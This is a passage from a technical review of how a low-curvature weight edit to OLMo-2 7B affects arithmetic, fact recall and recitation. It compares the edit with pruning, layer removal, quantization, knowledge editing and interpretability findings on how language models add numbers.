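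These results support the view that arithmetic relies at least partly on shared mechanisms. The test problems were not in the calibration text, so whatever that text protected must also have helped solve new problems. But a table of partial answers could also have helped, because sums of small numbers recur often in grade-school problems.

Knowledge editing provides evidence from OLMo-2 itself. Methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit change a weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. To preserve the model's other behavior, they try to keep the matrix's output unchanged on a reference text, usually Wikipedia. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the only information these methods use from the reference text is its activation covariance, the table $A$ in K-FAC.

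After 2,000 edits, the version of OLMo-2 7B trained to follow instructions scored 35.2% on GSM8K when the reference text was Wikipedia and 48.5% when it was a sample of the model's main training text. The same change of reference raised its score on a programming test from 14.0% to 23.8%, but its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose only from 52.7% to 55.2%. Even the better GSM8K score is far below the 85.1% that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports for the unedited model, although the two tests may have used different settings. A reference sample that matches the training text therefore protects arithmetic better than an encyclopedia does, but still protects it poorly.

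Kwon and colleagues got better results by having the model write its own reference text, starting each passage from one random token. After 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit, another model, Qwen3-8B, scored 79.9% on GSM8K with self-written text and 10.9% with Wikipedia text. The researchers don't distinguish lost reasoning from a broken answer format, so the lower score may exaggerate the damage to arithmetic.

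### Why small changes can be harmless

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a model's weights along low-curvature directions can be safe, even if arithmetic depends on those directions. Its method trains new facts into a model but allows the weights to change only along low-curvature directions, which it finds with K-FAC. It ranks directions as the Goodfire edit does, but it adds information along the low-curvature ones, whereas the Goodfire edit removes them.

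In each of three experiments, they taught 3,000 new facts to Llama 3 8B, using curvature statistics from Wikipedia. Average performance on other abilities fell by less than 1%. GSM8K accuracy was 73.5% before training and between 74.0% and 76.5% after. These scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests the test used 200 questions, so the increase could easily be chance. Ordinary training on the same facts, without the restriction, lowered GSM8K accuracy to between 18% and 59%.

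The restriction worked reasonably well even when it protected only the top 50% of curvature mass. At that setting, training could change every direction that an edit keeping the top 60% would have erased.

The difference is largely one of size, because the damage, $\tfrac12 h\delta^2$, grows with the square of the change. In the earlier example of a rarely used direction, removing a component of size 0.5 raised the loss by 6.25 on each token that needed it. Changing the same component by 0.02 would raise the loss by only 0.01.

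The two edits also change the weights differently. Learning a new fact changes them in whatever way helps with that fact, which usually has little to do with what they already store. Setting millions of components to zero at once moves each one by exactly the amount that cancels its contribution.

CrispEdit could therefore succeed even if flat directions store information the model uses. Its tests didn't include recitation or trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, so it may have overwritten some rare facts without affecting the scores. Its success is still some evidence against the idea that arithmetic depends on extremely fine adjustments along these directions, since adding thousands of new facts didn't hurt performance on GSM8K.

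Shrinking the low-curvature components of OLMo-2 by 10%, then 20%, and so on until they are removed would connect the two results. If the formula holds, halving them should do only a quarter of the damage of removing them. Recitation might disappear well before arithmetic suffers, or the two might decline together.

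## What other kinds of damage do to the same abilities

If arithmetic and closed-book recall are the first abilities to fail in any damaged model, edits that ignore curvature should harm them too. BSN provided one comparison, and engineers have produced many more while trying to make language models smaller and cheaper by deleting weights or whole layers, or by storing weights with fewer bits. None of these experiments repeats all four of the Goodfire task groups, but together they cover most of the pattern.

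### Facts fail before reading

Jin, Clement and colleagues found part of the pattern in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), two years before the Goodfire work. They set individual weights to zero in four models with 13 to 33 billion weights. For each task, they recorded how many weights they could zero before average accuracy fell by 5% of its starting value.

| Task | Where the answer can come from | Weights removable |
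|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | Memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | Memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA with evidence | Memory or prompt | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions with evidence | Memory or prompt | 60% |
| DisentQA | Prompt | 70% |
| Classifying numbers from examples | Prompt | 60–70% |

In DisentQA, the supplied text gives an invented answer, and the model has to repeat it. An answer recalled from memory would be wrong, so the test avoids a weakness of TriviaQA-Open, where the model may answer some questions correctly from memory rather than from the article.

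In the last task, the prompt shows 32 examples, each with four whole numbers and a label that follows a hidden rule. The model then has to label a new set of numbers. There are only two or four possible labels, so correct guesses hide some of the damage. Because the answer is only a category, the task also doesn't test whether the model can still compute exact sums.

With half their weights removed, the models had lost more than 5% of their closed-book TriviaQA accuracy, but no more than 5% when the prompt contained evidence. The edited OLMo-2 looks similar, keeping 83% of its accuracy on its version of the closed-book test and 95% on its version of the test with evidence.

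The pruning method uses some information about curvature, because it relies on sample text to decide which weights matter. But Jin and colleagues also compared unpruned models from the OPT family, which come in several sizes and were all trained on the same amount of text. Going from 30 billion weights to 13 billion reduced accuracy by more than 5% on both closed-book tests. On the two tests that supplied factual evidence, a model with 6.7 billion weights stayed within 5% of the largest model's accuracy.

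They conjecture that the number of weights needed for facts grows with the number of independent facts, while a small shared set may be enough for learning from a prompt. For facts, this agrees with the lookup reading. If they are right, any loss of capacity should lower closed-book scores more than open-book scores. Finding this pattern after the curvature edit is therefore weak evidence that low-curvature directions in particular hold facts.

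The damage also depends on which type of layer is pruned. When the researchers pruned only one type in a 13-billion-weight LLaMA model, removing 60% of the MLP weights reduced accuracy on closed-book TriviaQA 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. The two cuts did similar harm to number classification. An edit confined to MLP layers, like Goodfire's, should hurt recall more than one spread over the whole model.

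Later work mostly agrees about facts. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that factual question answering drops abruptly as pruning increases, while reasoning declines gradually, with the prediction of ordinary text in between. Large older models barely changed until they had lost 50–60% of their weights, but small recent ones, such as the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2, got worse much sooner. OLMo-2 7B resembles the recent models. Its main training set contains over 500 tokens per weight, compared with 77 for the older LLaMA model, so the limits from 2023 are probably too high for it.

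Pruning can still damage a model's ability to use information from the prompt, though. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang and Lange (2026) pruned four models, retrained them, and had them issue commands to household devices. Models of the standard design tolerated only a little pruning before they got sharply worse. They tended to get situation-specific details wrong, such as the device or setting, before they got the general kind of action wrong. Pruning may therefore do more harm to tasks that need one exact detail from the prompt than to trivia questions with the answer in a supplied article.

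### Sums and brackets fail together

Deleting whole layers clearly harms arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues measured the probability of correct answers to short sums after removing single layers. They also removed a quarter of the layers from three models, and average accuracy on the sums fell from 72.5% to 29%. Retraining the shortened models on responses from the intact ones raised accuracy only to 51.1%.

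Each answer is a single digit, so mistakes can't build up as the model writes it. The low-tolerance explanation has the same problem here as with Goodfire's two-digit sums.

The researchers also created 200 Python expressions, each missing its final closing bracket, and asked the model to add it. The table shows the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B model.

| Test | Intact | A quarter of layers removed | After retraining |
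|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, first digit only | 96% | 37% | 74% |
| Sums, free-form answer | 80% | 22% | 59% |
| Closing bracket | 85% | 40% | 49.5% |

Picking at random among the three kinds of bracket would score about 33%, so the shortened model had lost nearly all of this skill.

Bracket matching follows the rule that the last bracket opened must close first. A model can't have stored an answer for every possible expression, and code is too common in training text for the rule to be rare. If bracket matching can fail without damage to stored answers, arithmetic can too. This argument isn't conclusive, because a model could solve many expressions by copying the type of the latest opening bracket, without tracking which brackets are still open. Deleting a layer also differs from the curvature edit because it removes attention along with the MLP, and with them a whole processing step that later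 layers depend on.

OLMo-2 scored zero on the bracket test in BIG-Bench Hard even before the curvature edit, so the edit's effect on bracket matching is unknown. The 200 Python expressions should be easier. If the edited model could still complete them, a general loss of precision would be a poor explanation for its arithmetic failures. Its scores on Boolean expressions are already evidence against that explanation, because those problems are also exact, nested and governed by rules.

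### Whether retraining brings arithmetic back

Shrestha and colleagues next gave the shortened models favorable conditions by retraining every weight on about 54,000 worked solutions to GSM8K's training problems. They then tested the models on new GSM8K problems. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0.9% to a peak of 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the cut. Qwen reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4% originally, and Mistral 7B reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. Bad training data can't explain Llama's shortfall, because 86% of its training solutions were correct.

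Training on more text may not be enough to restore math ability either. Minitron, a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After additional tuning, it still scored only 23.9% on GSM8K, about half its baseline.

Small sums appear so often in grade-school solutions that a model that had only lost a table of them should have had many chances to relearn it. The slow recovery suggests that the missing layers did something harder to replace. Researchers could run a similar experiment on the curvature edit, which leaves every layer in place, by briefly retraining the edited OLMo-2 on half of all two-digit sums and testing it on the other half. If only the practiced sums came back, the model would be storing whole answers, whereas equal recovery in both halves would more likely mean that it was repairing a shared procedure or a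 table of partial answers.

### What kind of mistake the shortened model makes

Some of the shortened models' errors resemble those of the edited OLMo-2. In one problem, a model correctly sets up the multiplication of 32 chickens by 6 eggs a day but gets 364, nearly twice the correct answer of 192. It then multiplies 364 by 7 and gets 2,448 instead of 2,548. This second error is in a single digit, much like the 220 that the edited OLMo-2 gave for 260.

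Shrestha and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen model and 100 from a shortened version retrained on general instructions. The number of answers with only reasoning errors was 67 for the intact model and 66 for the shortened one, while the number with only calculation errors rose from 14 to 23. The researchers conclude that calculation accounts for a larger share of the shortened model's failures.

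But the shortened model also fails far more often, 70.6% of the time compared with 10.6%. Multiplying each kind of error's share by the model's failure rate gives the share of all problems that fail because of that error.

| Error | Intact Qwen | Shortened and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 7.1% | 46.6% |
| Calculation only | 1.5% | 16.2% |
| Both | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| Format or answer extraction | 1.9% | 4.2% |

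Reasoning errors account for about two-thirds of the increase in errors. The exact split is uncertain because the samples contain only 100 items each, but deleting layers clearly damaged more than arithmetic. Goodfire attributes the edited OLMo-2's losses on GSM8K largely to arithmetic. If a count of its errors by type confirmed that, the curvature edit would differ from layer removal in the mix of errors it causes, which can't be determined from GSM8K scores alone.

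Summarization is a less reliable point of contrast. It held up well in most cases when the researchers removed a single layer. After they removed a quarter of the layers and retrained, Qwen kept 86% of its summarization score and 33% of its GSM8K score, but Llama kept about 75% of each. When they removed only Llama's last two layers and retrained it, it kept 87% of its GSM8K score and 4% of its summarization score. That drop in summarization probably has more to do with the form of the output than with understanding. With one set of eight layers removed, Llama kept either 7% or 75% of its summarization score, depending on whose responses the researchers used for retraining.

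### A cut that improved factual answers

One kind of cut improves fact recall, which general damage should not do. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which replaces one weight matrix with an approximation that keeps only its largest SVD components. They tested it on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, using CounterFact, a set of factual prompts such as one asking for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. Reducing one late MLP matrix raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1% without retraining.

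Accuracy improved most on facts that appeared less often in the training data, the opposite of what Merullo and colleagues saw in Relations. On the questions that LASER corrected, the original model had mostly answered with words like "the" and "of." When Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only the matrix components that LASER discards, it produced either these common words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language. They suggest that the large and small components had produced conflicting outputs.

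*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) gives a more specific explanation. MLP layers learn which words commonly follow others. For example, "the" is a good guess after "in" whatever the sentence is about. Reducing the rank of an MLP matrix weakens these associations, so the model can instead give an answer that depends on the rest of the sentence. Similarly, when the edit removed a memorized label from Goodfire's image model, the model gave the true label.

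LASER is therefore evidence against the simplest location explanation, that any large cut to late MLP layers harms closed-book recall. But it is a selective case, because the researchers searched over layers and matrices for the cut that helped most, and the same operation did harm in early layers. LASER's cut was also gentler than the curvature edit. It raised GPT-J's perplexity by about 4%, while the curvature edit raised OLMo-2's by 20%. Still, LASER uses the same kind of cut as Goodfire's SVD edit, so we can't assume that the SVD-edited OLMo-2 lost its facts.

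### Suppressing recitation without losing the arithmetic

Collateral damage is easier to see in a small model that does only arithmetic. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) compared ways of suppressing recitation in models trained on multiplication sequences, some of which were corrupted with noise. The unedited model recited 34.6% of the test passages and got 97.0% of ordinary test problems right, so it had evidently learned a method that worked on problems it hadn't memorized.

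| Method | Recitation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 97.0% |
| Hard concrete (switches off neurons) | 0% | 75.0% |
| Slimming (switches off neurons) | 0% | 63.3% |
| BSN (switches off weights) | 0.7% | 92.0% |
| Gated steering (adjusts activations) | 0% | 97.0% |

Switching off neurons removed the recitation but also ruined a fifth to a third of the correct answers. In small language models trained on noisy text, the same two methods removed all recitation with no rise in perplexity, though perplexity can miss the loss of a narrow skill. The ruined answers directly support the coarse-edit reading, that an edit aimed at memorized material can seriously harm arithmetic that generalizes.

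The last method in the table leaves the weights alone. Zhang and colleagues first compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the memorized text, and flag the tokens to which the main model gives a higher probability. From the activations and gradients at those tokens, they compute a direction $u$ that detects likely recitation and a direction $v$ that counteracts it. As the model writes, they replace the activation vector $h$ with

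$$h' = h-\beta\,(u\cdot h)\,v$$

whenever $|u\cdot h|$ exceeds a threshold, where $\beta$ sets the strength. Otherwise, they leave $h$ unchanged.

Recitation and calculation must therefore be separable in the activations of the small multiplication models, even though cutting neurons damages both. That may not hold in larger models. In Qwen2.5 7B, after extra training on GSM8K, the same kind of gate reduced recitation of training answers from 99.7% to 53.8%, but the model's utility score fell from 0.98 to 0.78. A stricter gate, which acts only after two detections in a row, kept utility at 0.94 but left recitation at 84.8%. Solutions to word problems consist largely of calculation, so reciting them may be hard to separate from solving them.

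### Recitation fails under almost any damage

The curvature edit changed only MLP layers, but cuts to attention also reduce recitation. Each attention layer contains several heads, which separately gather information from earlier tokens. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained an on-off switch for every head to find those that a model didn't need for predicting Wikipedia text. Switching off 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, reduced the number of 32-token passages it recited from 5,540 to 473 and improved its perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text from 10.1 to 9.2.

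After 729 heads were removed at random, the model recited even fewer passages, 330 on average, but perplexity rose to 147. The choice of heads therefore greatly affected ordinary prediction but hardly affected how well recitation was suppressed.

This is partly because exact matching is a strict test. If the cut left each of the 32 tokens with an independent 92.6% chance of being right, the model would recite 8.5% of the passages, the same share that survived the targeted cut. Stopping recitation is therefore weak evidence that an edit has found where a model stores text. The researchers tested neither arithmetic nor factual questions, so their results don't show whether those abilities would have survived.

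### Removing the weights that mathematics uses most

In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) tried to damage only mathematical ability. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input, once on GSM8K and once on a general test. In every layer, they set to zero the weights that scored in the top 1% for GSM8K but not in the top 1% for the general test.

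Llama 3.1 8B lost 98% of its GSM8K accuracy but only 4.7% of its accuracy on RACE, a reading-comprehension test. When the researchers used MMLU without its quantitative subjects as the general test, Qwen3 4B lost 96.6% on GSM8K and 6.8% on MMLU. The weights removed here are large and have strong inputs, whereas the curvature edit discards patterns that are weak or have little effect on the loss. A model's mathematics can evidently collapse under either kind of cut, so the collapse alone isn't evidence that mathematics depends specially on low-curvature directions.

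The contrast between tests is less impressive than it looks. The method is designed to spare the weights that the general test uses most. RACE and MMLU also require only a choice among options, while a GSM8K solution runs to several sentences, so damage to the model's writing would show up mainly in GSM8K. In one case, removing just 16,000 weights from Qwen3 4B raised its GSM8K score from 73.5% to about 88%, largely because the model began to follow the required answer format.

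The opposite intervention is more specific to arithmetic. Multiplying the selected weights by 1.1 in a one-billion-weight Llama model raised its GSM8K accuracy from 34% to as much as 37%. Shomali and colleagues found that the newly correct solutions mostly kept the original reasoning and fixed a calculation. The gain is only about seven questions out of 200, but it fits the idea that calculation in small models often fails by a narrow margin, so a modest change in the weights can fix or break it.

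### Rounding the weights

Quantization changes every weight slightly. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* reports that storing a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model's weights in three bits cut its accuracy on competition mathematics from 85.6% to 47.0%. But given the same preceding text, the original and quantized models differed least in their predictions at mathematical and formatting tokens and most at words such as "wait" and "but." This suggests that arithmetic is not the first ability to fail under every kind of damage. If it were, calculated digits should have been among the first tokens to change.

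This fits the rise in "overthinking" errors, which made up most of the additional mistakes. Lowering the probability of 50 hesitation words removed up to 58% of them, which means much of the lost accuracy did not come from worse arithmetic. The other kinds of error still more than doubled, from 53 to 126. Copying could also hide damage to arithmetic, because many digits in a worked solution repeat earlier ones and the model has to calculate only a few.

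*ReQAT* (2026), a study of four-bit rounding, reports that rounding shifts some probability from the correct digits and operators to wrong alternatives, even though these are usually the tokens a reasoning model predicts most confidently. A long solution gives even small shifts many chances to cause an error. This is consistent with the extra calculation errors that Li and colleagues counted, though the harm from rounding is not specific to arithmetic.

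### What is particular to the curvature edit

The loss of recitation is the most generic part of the Goodfire pattern, since even random cuts to attention cause it. The gap between recalling facts and reading them is nearly as generic, because it also appears in small, unedited models. LASER and BSN show that an edit can avoid this gap, but neither shows that the gap is a sign of low curvature.

Other kinds of damage often harm arithmetic, though not inevitably. Deleting layers and switching off neurons both harm it badly, while BSN and gated steering can suppress recitation with much less harm to it. None of these other experiments reproduces the combination of worse arithmetic and intact multistep logic. Layer removal comes closest to testing for it, and reasoning errors grew there along with arithmetic errors. But none of the studies tested their damaged models on Boolean expressions or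 chains of truth-tellers and liars, so the combination could turn out to be ordinary.

For now, general damage explains the loss of arithmetic more easily than it explains the survival of logic. But the survival of logic doesn't favor the explanation that models look up memorized sums over the explanation that arithmetic relies on rarely used mechanisms, since logic may survive only because processing ordinary text requires the same mechanisms.

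## How language models do arithmetic

Damaging a model can show that its arithmetic is fragile, but not how it does arithmetic. Researchers have also traced individual sums through several intact models, layer by layer and neuron by neuron. None of these studies used OLMo-2 7B, but most used Llama 3 8B or GPT-J, which are about the same size. Most also used bare arithmetic problems with single-token answers.

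### Neurons that each respond to a pattern

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether models calculate with a general algorithm or remember answers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. To find the parts of each model that do arithmetic, they used only problems that the model got right.

Researchers mainly used activation patching to find which components of a model matter for arithmetic. They saved the model's activations on one problem, such as 21 + 17, then ran the model on another, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one component's activation with the saved one. If this made the model less confident in 158, the correct answer, or more confident in 38, the answer to the first problem, the component mattered for the calculation. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last token, the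 equals sign. MLP layers in the second half of the model then raised the score of the correct answer.

When the researchers replaced the activations of everything outside this circuit with their averages, the model kept 96% of its performance. This figure measures how close the right answer's score comes to the highest score of any token, not how often the model answers correctly.

A neuron in an MLP layer is one entry in the product of the gate and up outputs, together with the down-matrix weights that multiply that entry. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for arithmetic, and many of them fired for a pattern a person can name. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a particular remainder.

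Three such neurons could together solve 226 − 68 if one favored results from 150 to 180, another favored numbers ending in 8, and a third favored numbers below 165. The first two would leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third would leave only 158. In the real model, each neuron adds a little to the scores of many numbers, and the right answer gets the highest total score.

The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems less. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because several kinds of neuron contribute to each answer.

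Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. An edit that slightly weakened many of these neurons could therefore cause wrong answers without deleting any stored answers.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics," which is "neither robust algorithms nor memorization." But they also call each neuron a memorized rule, so their results don't clearly support either side of the argument about OLMo-2.

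*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) looked for the same neurons in word problems and Python code. In three Llama 3 models, the most important neurons overlapped across all three formats, most strongly at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. When Llama 3 8B solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction.

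The copied activations may already contain the answer by these layers, so that result shows at least that the model represents the answer in a similar way in all three formats. If OLMo-2 does the same, separate mechanisms are unlikely to explain why the edit damaged bare sums more than the calculations in word problems.

### Addition by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first studied how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

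In all three models, the vector for a number $a$ is approximately a fixed matrix times a list of nine values:

$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]\quad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

Each value of $T$ gives a circle on which positions repeat every $T$ numbers. With $T=10$, for example, 7, 17 and 47 share the same point. The first value, $a$ itself, stretches the circles along a line, so the whole shape is called a helix.

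On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. With $T=10$, each step is 36°, so 47 is at 252° and 38 is at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. With $T=100$, each step is 3.6°, so the two numbers are at 169.2° and 136.8°. These add up to 306°, the position of 85.

The large circle alone would be enough if the model were perfectly precise, but 84 and 86 are only 3.6° away from 85 on it. On the circle with $T=2$, they are on the opposite side from 85, so the small circles help the model choose between close neighbors. The method doesn't need a separate step to carry a digit, because going past a full turn of a circle has the same effect.

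To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers replaced its real vector for a number with the nine-value approximation. For addition, the approximation had 86% of the real vector's effect on the answer's score at the best layer, compared with only 66% for multiplication by 1.5. The evidence for this account is therefore stronger for addition than for multiplication, which many word problems also require.

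Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that adds the angles. They suspect that the model uses an identity such as

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y .$$

They also found weaker evidence for the method in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, perhaps because its MLP layers, like OLMo-2's, have a gate matrix.

### A small addition module

Goodfire researchers, including Merullo and Lewis, who worked on the curvature edit, later found more of the missing step in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), they asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The researchers had expected it to move around a circle of 12 months.

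The researchers confirmed this by copying the relevant part of the model's internal state from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, after which the model tended to answer 14. The same test revealed the correct sum in 63% of the questions that the model got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October.

Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching them off lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups, each working on one circle.

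Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of this work, uses 6 + 8 as an example. The group for $T=2$ adds 0 and 0 to get 0, so the answer is even. The group for $T=5$ adds 1 and 3 to get 4. The group for $T=10$ adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers 4, 14, 24 and so on all fit these results, and larger circles pick out 14.

The gate matrix may help with the arithmetic. A neuron multiplies what its gate weights read by what its up weights read, and the identity above also multiplies a value from one number by a value from the other. In sums with months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number through the gate weights and the other through the up weights. But in ordinary sums, all 28 read both numbers through both sets of weights, so the multiplication isn't as simple as in the identity.

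The account is incomplete in other ways. The researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to change the model's answer by moving its position on them. They may also have missed neurons for the larger circles, since most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums of two large numbers.

These circles make the pattern-matching neurons easier to understand. A neuron that fires for even numbers responds to a number's position on the circle with $T=2$, and one that fires for numbers ending in 5 responds to the position on the circle with $T=10$. Nikankin and colleagues consider circular features only part of the mechanism, but the two descriptions are largely compatible, since pattern matching describes what individual neurons respond to and the circles describe the pattern those neurons form together.

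### Estimating the size and looking up the last digit

Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, more explicitly describes addition as lookup. The researchers split the model's activity into features that each respond to a recognizable property of the text, and traced how these features affect one another.

For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. A second path computes the last digit, using a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" that activates one for "ends in 5." Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

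The researchers call the digit-pair feature part of a lookup table and compare it to the addition table that people memorize. But the feature is also active in many texts with no written sum. In one table of astronomical measurements, it helps predict when an observation will end. In citations of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year from the volume number. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the model can find the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, which again combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 and gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

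### Why a lookup table can also be general

There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers but only 100 ordered pairs of last digits, so each entry in a table of last digits applies to 81 two-digit sums. It also applies to sums of longer numbers, including ones that never appeared in the training text. The table is a lookup mechanism because it stores answers for particular inputs, but it is also part of a method that works for any sum.

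A memorized passage is different because it helps the model predict only one text. The evidence from these models suggests that they don't recall whole sums such as 47 + 38 = 85, but they may still look up partial answers and combine them.

The rotation method can also look like a table when we examine neurons one at a time. When Feucht and colleagues asked about hours, one neuron's gate weights responded to starting times that were multiples of 5, and its up weights responded when the number of hours to add left a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. That neuron resembles the entry for 0 + 1 in a five-by-five table. But 28 neurons are too few for each pair of last digits to have its own neuron, let alone for every circle. Each neuron therefore has to contribute to several sums, and the neurons' combined output indicates the answer.

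In Llama 3.1, a small group of neurons performs most of the computation for addition, and the same neurons add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Merullo and colleagues present their results as evidence of "idiosyncratic, narrowly-used structures" in math and fact retrieval. The addition module is narrow in that it relies on few neurons, but it is hardly idiosyncratic, since it handles all these kinds of addition. It fits the rare-use explanation, which describes mechanisms that are general but seldom needed.

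The different mechanisms would lead to different mistakes if the edit damaged them. The table shows what we would expect for 47 + 38.

| What the edit damages | Likely wrong answers | Other sums that fail |
|---|---|---|
| A stored answer to the whole sum | Any | None, except perhaps 38 + 47 |
| The entry for 7 + 8 | 83 or 87 | Sums with the same two last digits |
| Neurons for odd and even | 84 or 86 | Many unrelated sums |
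| The estimate of size | 75 or 95 | Many unrelated sums, usually with the last digit right |

The edited OLMo-2's answer of 220 instead of 260 in the sheep problem fits the last row. The two numbers have the same position on the circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 but differ on the larger ones. This is only one example, and all the numbers in that sum end in 0, which makes the last digit easy. Testing the edited model on all 8,100 two-digit sums and sorting its errors would be far more informative. Errors concentrated in a few pairs of last digits would be good evidence of a damaged table.

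These predictions apply to models that read each two-digit number as one token and write the answer as one token. Longer answers may require additional mechanisms. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies models that add several numbers and write the sum one token at a time. It describes each position in the sum by the total of its column, the carry from the column to its right, and the correct digit for that position.

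### Which layers produce the answer

Several methods indicate that the answer first appears just past the middle of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers. Nikankin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the answer from the last token's vector, and these were accurate from layer 16 onward.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, switched off attention from a chosen layer to the end of the model. When this began at layer 17, accuracy on three-digit sums fell to about zero. When it began at layer 18, accuracy stayed at 99.9% or higher. Attention has evidently delivered everything the last token needs by then, and the MLP layers can finish without it. This agrees well with the addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. (Researchers don't all number layers the same way, so differences of one layer mean little.)

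GPT-J has 28 layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that its MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 mainly turn it into the answer token.

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) studied GPT-NeoX-20B, an older and larger model with 44 layers. They applied the model's final output step to the vector after each layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. For sums up to 99, the right answer began to appear at layer 26 and became the top prediction around layers 32 to 34. For larger sums, it appeared around layers 35 to 40. This method detects an answer only once it is in the form the output step uses, so the model may have worked out the sum earlier.

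The last column of the table lists the layers at the same relative depth as layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which also has 32 layers.

| Model | Layers | Sum takes shape | Answer emerges as a token | Same depth as the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and 3.1 8B | 32 | 16–18 | Later layers | 23–25 |
| GPT-J | 28 | 14–18 | 19–27 | 20–22 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 44 | Not measured | 26–34 (small sums), 35–40 (large) | 32–34 |

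If OLMo-2 adds numbers the way Llama 3 and GPT-J do, the edit was in layers too late to damage the main addition step. The edit changed nothing before layer 23, so when the original and edited models compute the first token of an answer to the same prompt, their activations are identical through layer 22. Any sum the original model has computed by then is also present in the edited model.

Researchers could check this by training a classifier to read the sum from OLMo-2's activations after layer 22. If the classifier could reliably read 85 for 47 + 38 when the edited model gives a different answer, the edit must have damaged the conversion of the sum into an answer. Even an undamaged model can fail this way, as the Llama model did when it computed the correct sum but gave the wrong month.

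But the later layers also help determine the answer. The neuron that favors results from 150 to 180 is in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B, at the same depth as the edit. An edit there could remove some of the support that the right answer needs to score higher than nearby numbers.

Yan's other experiments suggest how these late layers represent a sum. Subtracting the direction for a tens digit of 2 from the last token's vector and adding the one for 5 can change an answer from 423 to 453. But directions learned from answers with one hundreds digit usually failed on answers with another, unless Yan first rotated them to fit. This fits the suggestion by Merullo and colleagues that arithmetic needs specialized directions, since these directions mostly work for only one hundreds digit. However, the sets of directions for different hundreds digits lie in a small shared space, so the curvature calculation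 may not treat them as separate.

These results make the location explanation more plausible. By this depth in Llama 3 8B, only the MLPs are still needed for a sum, and the edit changed MLPs. The same late layers also produce the answer to a Boolean expression, but there the model only has to choose between True and False. For a sum, it has to distinguish 85 from 84, 86 and many other numbers, so the same disturbance could change far more answers. This would explain why arithmetic failed and logic survived without assuming that arithmetic depends on memorized answers.

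### What training text contributes

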